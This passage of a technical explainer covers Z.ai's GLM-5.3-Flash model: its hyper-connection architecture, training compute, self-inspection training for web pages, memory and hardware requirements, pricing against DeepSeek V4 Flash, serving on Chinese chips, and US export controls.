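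Those tests did not involve IndexPool or inputs close to a million tokens. HelixML limited its server to 262,144 tokens, partly because of a software bug affecting longer prompts, and had not yet tested how well the model recalled details. Users with very long inputs therefore have reason to run their own recall tests, for example by placing a few facts at different depths in the input and asking about them.

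One early user found the model reasoning on and on without reaching an answer, a problem that someone who appeared to work at Z.ai reproduced. The user suspected IndexPool, but it is not the most likely cause, because another user had seen similar behaviour in Kimi K3, which has no indexer, and a third found that the lowest reasoning effort fixed the problem.

### Four parallel streams between layers

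Z.ai also changed how information travels from one layer to the next. In most language models, a layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)

This residual connection gives information from early layers a direct path to later ones. Hyper-connections widen the path into several parallel streams. In GLM-5.3-Flash there are four, and the model mixes them around every attention and feed-forward step:

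X_{l+1} = A_l X_l + b_l F_l(c_l X_l)

X_l contains the four streams. The weights c_l combine them into one input for the layer, b_l distributes the layer's output among them, and the matrix A_l mixes the old streams. This lets the model carry more information between layers without making the layers four times as wide.

The mixing can amplify the signal. With 45 layers and two steps in each, a token passes through 90 mixing matrices. If each one increased the signal by 10%, it would grow by a factor of 1.1^90, or more than 5,000, which could ruin training. A 10% decrease each time would leave almost nothing of the original signal.

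Researchers at DeepSeek proposed a remedy, Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC). It requires A_l to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1. The "manifold" is the set of matrices that meet these conditions. During training, the software repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until their sums are close to 1.

With two streams holding the values 10 and 2, for example, a permitted mixture is:

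0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4

The total is 12 before and after mixing. Each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, so the mixing can't make the signal grow. This holds through the whole stack of layers because the product of two such mixing matrices also meets the conditions.

Z.ai says mHC makes the model scale more efficiently, but it has apparently not published results comparing GLM-5.3-Flash with and without it. DeepSeek's V4 models also use mHC, so at least two developers have found it worth the extra complexity.

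### Thirty trillion tokens of text, images and video

Z.ai trained the new base model on 30 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 28.5 trillion for GLM-5. The new training data includes images and video. NVIDIA lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text but gives no amounts for the rest, so the visual share could be small or very large.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active weight per token. For GLM-5.3-Flash, that is 6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion, or about 3.2 × 10^24 operations. The figure for GLM-5, which has 40 billion active weights, is about 6.8 × 10^24. By this estimate, the newer model took roughly half as much compute, though the estimate leaves out attention and the later stages of training. Z.ai reports that the new base model remained competitive with GLM-5's on most tests.

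A separate 24-layer vision encoder turns pictures into vectors that the language layers can process alongside text. For video, the SGLang guide gives a sampling rate of two frames per second and a maximum of 240,000 visual tokens, nearly a quarter of the context window. A fault visible for less than half a second, such as a flicker in an animation, could fall between two sampled frames.

### Learning to inspect its own pages

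Code for a web page can run without errors and still produce a bad layout. For example, a menu might cover the heading, or a button might run off the edge of a phone screen. These faults may be hard to find in the code but obvious in a screenshot.

Z.ai therefore trained the model to write a web page, open it in a browser, look at the result, and change the code if something is wrong. For this training, the company generated practice tasks in which the model had to use a working environment, inspect its own output, and improve it over several rounds. The model also had to learn when a screenshot was worth taking, since each one takes time and uses tokens.

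For web interfaces, Z.ai added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Scoring a page is hard because an attractive screenshot doesn't show whether the buttons work, so Z.ai used agents to check pages by following the steps a user would take. On a shop's website, for example, an agent might add an item to the basket, change the quantity and try to pay.

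Z.ai has given no figure for how much this training helped. DeepSWE and most of the model's other published coding results don't measure this, because the tests run the code without checking how the page looks. Developers need a harness that can take screenshots and send them back to the model, or it has to judge a page from its code alone.

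## Running the model: memory, price and Chinese chips

People can use GLM-5.3-Flash by paying Z.ai or another host per token, or by downloading the weights and running the model themselves. Paying a host is far cheaper for most people, because the model needs expensive hardware that only pays for itself when many people share it.

### Memory for the weights and the cache

A computer has to keep all the weights in memory, although the model uses only 18 billion of them for each token. The size in gigabytes is roughly:

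321 × bits per weight / 8

This gives about 640 GB at 16 bits, 320 GB at 8 bits and 160 GB at 4 bits. Real files are a little larger. The vLLM guide lists the 8-bit version at 306 GiB (about 329 GB), and NVIDIA's compact package is 181 GB. A 4-bit version normally keeps some parts at higher precision and stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights, so it is sensible to allow about 200 GB.

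| Version | Memory for weights | Hardware with enough room |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 640 GB | Eight NVIDIA H200s (1,128 GB) |
| 8-bit, the standard download | 329 GB | Four H200s (564 GB) |
| 4-bit experts | 180–200 GB | Four RTX PRO 6000s (384 GB) |
| 2-bit experts | 98 GB | Four L40s (192 GB) |

Z.ai's standard release is the 8-bit version, so anyone who runs it gets full quality. The smaller versions round the weights more coarsely. A user who pointed out the 2-bit version on Hugging Face warned that it is noticeably worse on long agent tasks.

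The KV cache also needs memory, though much less than in an ordinary model. On HelixML's server, one conversation that filled the whole context window would have taken about 8 GB on each of the four processors, which a single user can usually spare. A company with many users needs more. The vLLM guide reports that four AMD MI355X processors running the 8-bit model have space for 14.9 million cached tokens, enough for 14 conversations of a million tokens or 114 of 128,000.

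### Why few individuals can run it at full quality

Data-centre processors such as the H200 cost tens of thousands of dollars each. It is cheaper to keep most of the experts in the computer's main memory and let its ordinary processor run them. The user who got about 18 tokens a second from two older NVIDIA cards did this, but on a machine with a 160-core server processor and 768 GB of memory, far more than a typical home computer has.

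The main limit on such a machine is how fast it can read its memory. To write one token, it has to read the active weights, which take about 18 GB at 8 bits. In theory, that user's main memory could deliver roughly 500 GB a second, enough for 28 tokens a second if all the active weights came from there. Adding processor cores would not raise this limit.

Reading long prompts was a bigger problem. The machine took 70 seconds to read 68,000 tokens, and its software couldn't reuse stored results from one step of an agent's work to the next. At that speed, the model would need almost three and a half hours to read the 11.9 million tokens in the 100-step session described earlier, and another 45 minutes to write its output.

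Four of NVIDIA's much newer GB300 processors are far faster. In the vLLM guide's standard test, they generated a token every 5.15 milliseconds for one user, or 194 a second. Handling 64 requests at once cut each user's speed by less than two-thirds, to 72 tokens a second, and raised the total 24-fold, to about 4,600. A busy host can therefore spread the cost of its hardware over many users, which a programmer running the model alone can't do.

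### What access costs

*GLM-5.3-Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026) lists the following rates, copied from Z.ai's price list on 29 August. The introductory discount ended at midnight on 9 September, Singapore time.

| Per million tokens | Introductory price | Full price |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.075 | $0.15 |
| Cached input | $0.015 | $0.03 |
| Output, including reasoning | $0.25 | $0.50 |

Suppose a session has 2 million input tokens, 78% of them cached from earlier steps, and 60,000 output tokens. At full price it costs:

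0.44 × $0.15 + 1.56 × $0.03 + 0.06 × $0.50 = $0.143

Without caching, the same session would cost $0.33. The longer 100-step session would cost about $0.41 if the provider cached everything it could, and $0.35 of that would be for rereading. The cached price therefore matters more than the other two prices in long agent sessions.

It also affects the comparison with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model Z.ai was trying to undercut. DeepSeek had more than doubled V4 Flash's output price in August, and the model's use on OpenCode then fell by half, according to LatePost's *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持*. LatePost compared Z.ai's full Chinese prices with DeepSeek's off-peak ones:

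| Yuan per million tokens | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Cached input | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Output | 2.80 | 4.50 |

LatePost concluded that GLM-5.3-Flash was cheaper in most ordinary uses. At these rates, the 2-million-token session would cost 0.88 yuan with GLM-5.3-Flash and 1.01 yuan with DeepSeek. But if the cached share rose from 78% to 90%, DeepSeek would be cheaper, at 0.66 yuan to GLM-5.3-Flash's 0.74. The costs are equal at a cached share of about 85%, which long agent sessions can easily exceed.

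Other companies sell access to the model. Cloudflare, an American company, charges the same three full prices as Z.ai, so a customer who doesn't want to send prompts to Z.ai doesn't have to pay more. CloudPrice, a price tracker, lists the reseller Aihubmix at about $0.11 for input and $0.39 for output.

Speed varied more than price among providers. Adi found that in late August Z.ai's own service generated about 49 tokens a second, compared with 86 for Together AI and 273 for Databricks. The 60,000 output tokens in the example would take 20 minutes at Z.ai's speed and less than four at Databricks'.

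Z.ai also sells a subscription for coding tools, from $18 a month. At the full token price, $18 would buy about 126 of the example sessions, or four a day. The plan allows three times as much use of GLM-5.3-Flash as of GLM-5.3, although GLM-5.3-Flash costs a tenth as much per token, so the subscription is a better deal for people who mainly want the larger GLM-5.3.

### When buying or renting hardware pays

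The number of sessions a day at which a company breaks even is the daily cost of its hardware divided by the price of one session. Suppose the company can rent four GB300s for $4 an hour each, a round figure for illustration. That comes to $384 a day:

$384 / $0.143 ≈ 2,700 sessions a day

Those sessions would use about 5.5 billion tokens. At the 29 million tokens a day that each person used through OpenCode in September, the company would need about 190 programmers. If they all worked the same eight hours, the processors would have to generate about 5,600 tokens a second. The vLLM guide's fastest result for 64 simultaneous requests is equivalent to 5,300 tokens a second, with prompts of only 8,000 tokens. So the company would probably need a second server before the first had paid for itself.

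At $2 an hour, the break-even point falls to about 95 programmers, which one server might be able to serve. The calculation leaves out the cost of the engineers who maintain the system. A company that can find a cheaper host than Z.ai would need even more use to break even.

Few companies will save money by running the model themselves unless they already own suitable idle processors. Privacy and lasting access are usually better reasons to do so.

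### The chips behind the preview

Z.ai says all of Ox Alpha's traffic ran on Chinese AI chips. Caixin's *智谱认领神秘模型“牛来” 测试期国产芯片提供全部推理算力* (2026) reported the same. During the week when the model was anonymous, many users refused to believe Z.ai was behind it because they thought the company lacked the computing power, according to Zhidongxi's *连夜实测智谱GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026).

Z.ai did not name the chips. LatePost heard that the suppliers might be Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, but Z.ai declined to comment.

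Accounts also differ on the number of chips. Z.ai cites "tens of thousands" in its technical description. LatePost and the trade publication All About Industries report more than 100,000, and the Chinese state outlet China.org.cn attributes a figure of 100,000 to Z.ai in *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026). The larger number might include chips that Z.ai held in reserve or used for other work, but none of these accounts explains the difference.

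The traffic doesn't settle the question. Caixin's figures for OpenRouter and OpenCode add up to about 67 trillion tokens over six days, an average of 130 million a second. If 100,000 chips shared that load, each would have handled about 1,300 tokens a second. Most of the tokens were probably cached and needed little computing, so a considerably smaller cluster could also have handled the traffic.

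### How Z.ai made the chips fast enough

According to Z.ai, the chips' main weakness was that they had too little memory and read it too slowly for inputs of up to a million tokens. The company's engineers built a special version of SGLang and used several methods to move less data or move it more efficiently.

#### Eight-bit numbers

Z.ai stored both the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token, in 8 bits. A common way to do this is to divide a group of numbers by a scale s and round the results to whole numbers:

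s = largest absolute value / 127

q = round(x / s)

For the values 1.27, −0.50 and 0.034, s is 0.01 and the stored numbers are 127, −50 and 3. Multiplying these by s gives 1.27, −0.50 and 0.03, so only the last value has changed. The stored numbers take half as much memory as 16-bit numbers, and many chips can multiply 8-bit whole numbers faster. Z.ai used a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit formats for the cache.

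#### Splitting the work

A layer's weights form large tables, which can be split across several chips. Each chip multiplies the token's vector by its part of the table, and the chips then combine their results. With eight chips, each reads only an eighth of the table. Z.ai split the linear attention layers this way, along with the final step that scores possible next tokens.

The chips spend some time exchanging results, so splitting works best within one server, where the connections are fastest. Z.ai also had each chip recompute some results or fetch them from other chips when that was faster than reading them from its own memory.

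#### Separate pools for encoding, reading and writing

Z.ai divided the cluster into three pools. One turns images and video into vectors, another reads the prompts, and the third writes the replies.

Reading and writing put different demands on a chip. A model can read thousands of tokens of a prompt together, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It normally writes one token at a time and spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. If the same chips did both, one user's 500,000-token prompt could interrupt other users' replies. Separate pools also let Z.ai add chips to whichever pool has a queue. But the reading pool has to send each conversation's cache to the writing pool, which requires a fast network.

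The vLLM guide describes a similar arrangement on 32 Huawei Ascend 910B chips, with two servers for reading and two for writing. This shows that the model can run on Huawei hardware without Z.ai's private software. The guide gives no speeds for that set-up and is not evidence that Z.ai used the same chips.

An agent running on GLM-5.3 helped Z.ai's engineers write and tune the low-level programs for the chips. Z.ai reports that all this work tripled the system's performance.

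### What parity with NVIDIA would mean

The threefold gain is relative to Z.ai's first version of the system on the same chips. Z.ai separately claims that the cluster reached "hardware efficiency and per-token cost comparable to mainstream NVIDIA GPUs". If both claims are right, the first version cost about three times as much per token as NVIDIA's chips would have.

Equal cost per token doesn't require equally fast chips. The cost depends on two numbers:

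cost per token = cost per hour / tokens per hour

Suppose an NVIDIA chip costs $3 an hour and processes 3,000 tokens a second, while a Chinese chip costs $1 an hour and processes 1,000. Both cost about $0.28 per million tokens, but the Chinese cluster needs three times as many chips to handle the same traffic. "Hardware efficiency" is also ambiguous. If it means the share of a chip's maximum speed that the software uses, a slow chip can be as efficient as a fast one.

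Z.ai didn't name the chips it used or the NVIDIA model it compared them with, and it gave no figures for purchase prices or electricity, so outsiders can't reproduce the comparison. A cheap Chinese electricity contract or a discount from a chip supplier could lower the cost per token without any improvement in the chips.

Later prices offer some indirect support. Cloudflare charges the same as Z.ai for the same weights, and it presumably doesn't run them on Chinese chips. If neither company loses money on the model, their costs can't be wildly different. But both could be losing money or making very little, and LatePost says Chinese developers use low prices to compete for traffic.

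Z.ai's own service generates 49 tokens a second, against 273 for Databricks. LatePost says the service's traffic runs on Chinese chips. Slower hardware could explain the gap, but so could Z.ai putting more users on each chip to save money. Even at equal cost, users would still wait longer for their answers.

Z.ai has credibly shown that it ran a capable model for a very large number of users. If its account of the hardware is accurate, it did so without American chips.

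### Z.ai and US export controls

Z.ai has reason to get its models running on Chinese chips. It is on the US Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it chips and other technology covered by American export rules. The US also restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. The listing does not in itself stop Americans from downloading weights that Z.ai has published.

Another rule would extend such controls to affiliates of listed companies. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended that rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The suspension doesn't remove Z.ai itself from the list.

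Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing time in other countries. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from avoiding existing controls this way. The rule restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

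These controls give Z.ai a reason to publicise its success with Chinese chips, since customers and investors may worry that it will run out of computing power. They also make the claim more plausible, because they gave the company a strong incentive to do the difficult engineering.

### Why serving a model doesn't show how it was trained

Z.ai's statement covers only the chips used to answer users' requests. The company has not disclosed what hardware it used to train GLM-5.3-Flash, and training is harder in several ways.

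Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, because it also requires calculating how each weight should change. A common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight to hold the weights, the changes and their running averages. For 320 billion weights, that is about 5.1 terabytes, compared with a third of a terabyte to run the 8-bit model.

Coordination is probably the greater obstacle. A company can serve users with thousands of separate copies of a model, so a server failure affects only the requests on that server. In training, thousands of chips work on the same set of weights and have to keep exchanging results, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up all the others.

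The amount of computation alone would not have ruled out training GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips. By the earlier estimate, the first stage took about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which 50,000 chips would finish in about a week if each sustained 100 trillion operations a second. The difficulty is keeping so many chips working together at that rate.

Z.ai has trained at least one smaller model, GLM-Image, on Chinese hardware. It announced in January 2026 that it had used Huawei's Ascend chips for that model, but made no such announcement for GLM-5, according to Digital Applied, a consultancy's blog. In June, DigitalToday reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. Z.ai does not appear to have confirmed this, and GLM-5.3-Flash has a different base model in any case.

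Serving and training overlap in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. Z.ai could produce those attempts on Chinese chips even if it updated the weights on other chips. All of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from later training, so cheap Chinese serving capacity could be quite valuable for future models.

News from November suggests that Z.ai still needs foreign computing for its largest models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.5 was due that month but may not appear until 2027 because of the new limits on computing outside China. If Z.ai could easily have moved the work to its domestic cluster, the limits should have mattered much less. But The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also blames new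 measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, so a chip shortage may explain only part of the delay.
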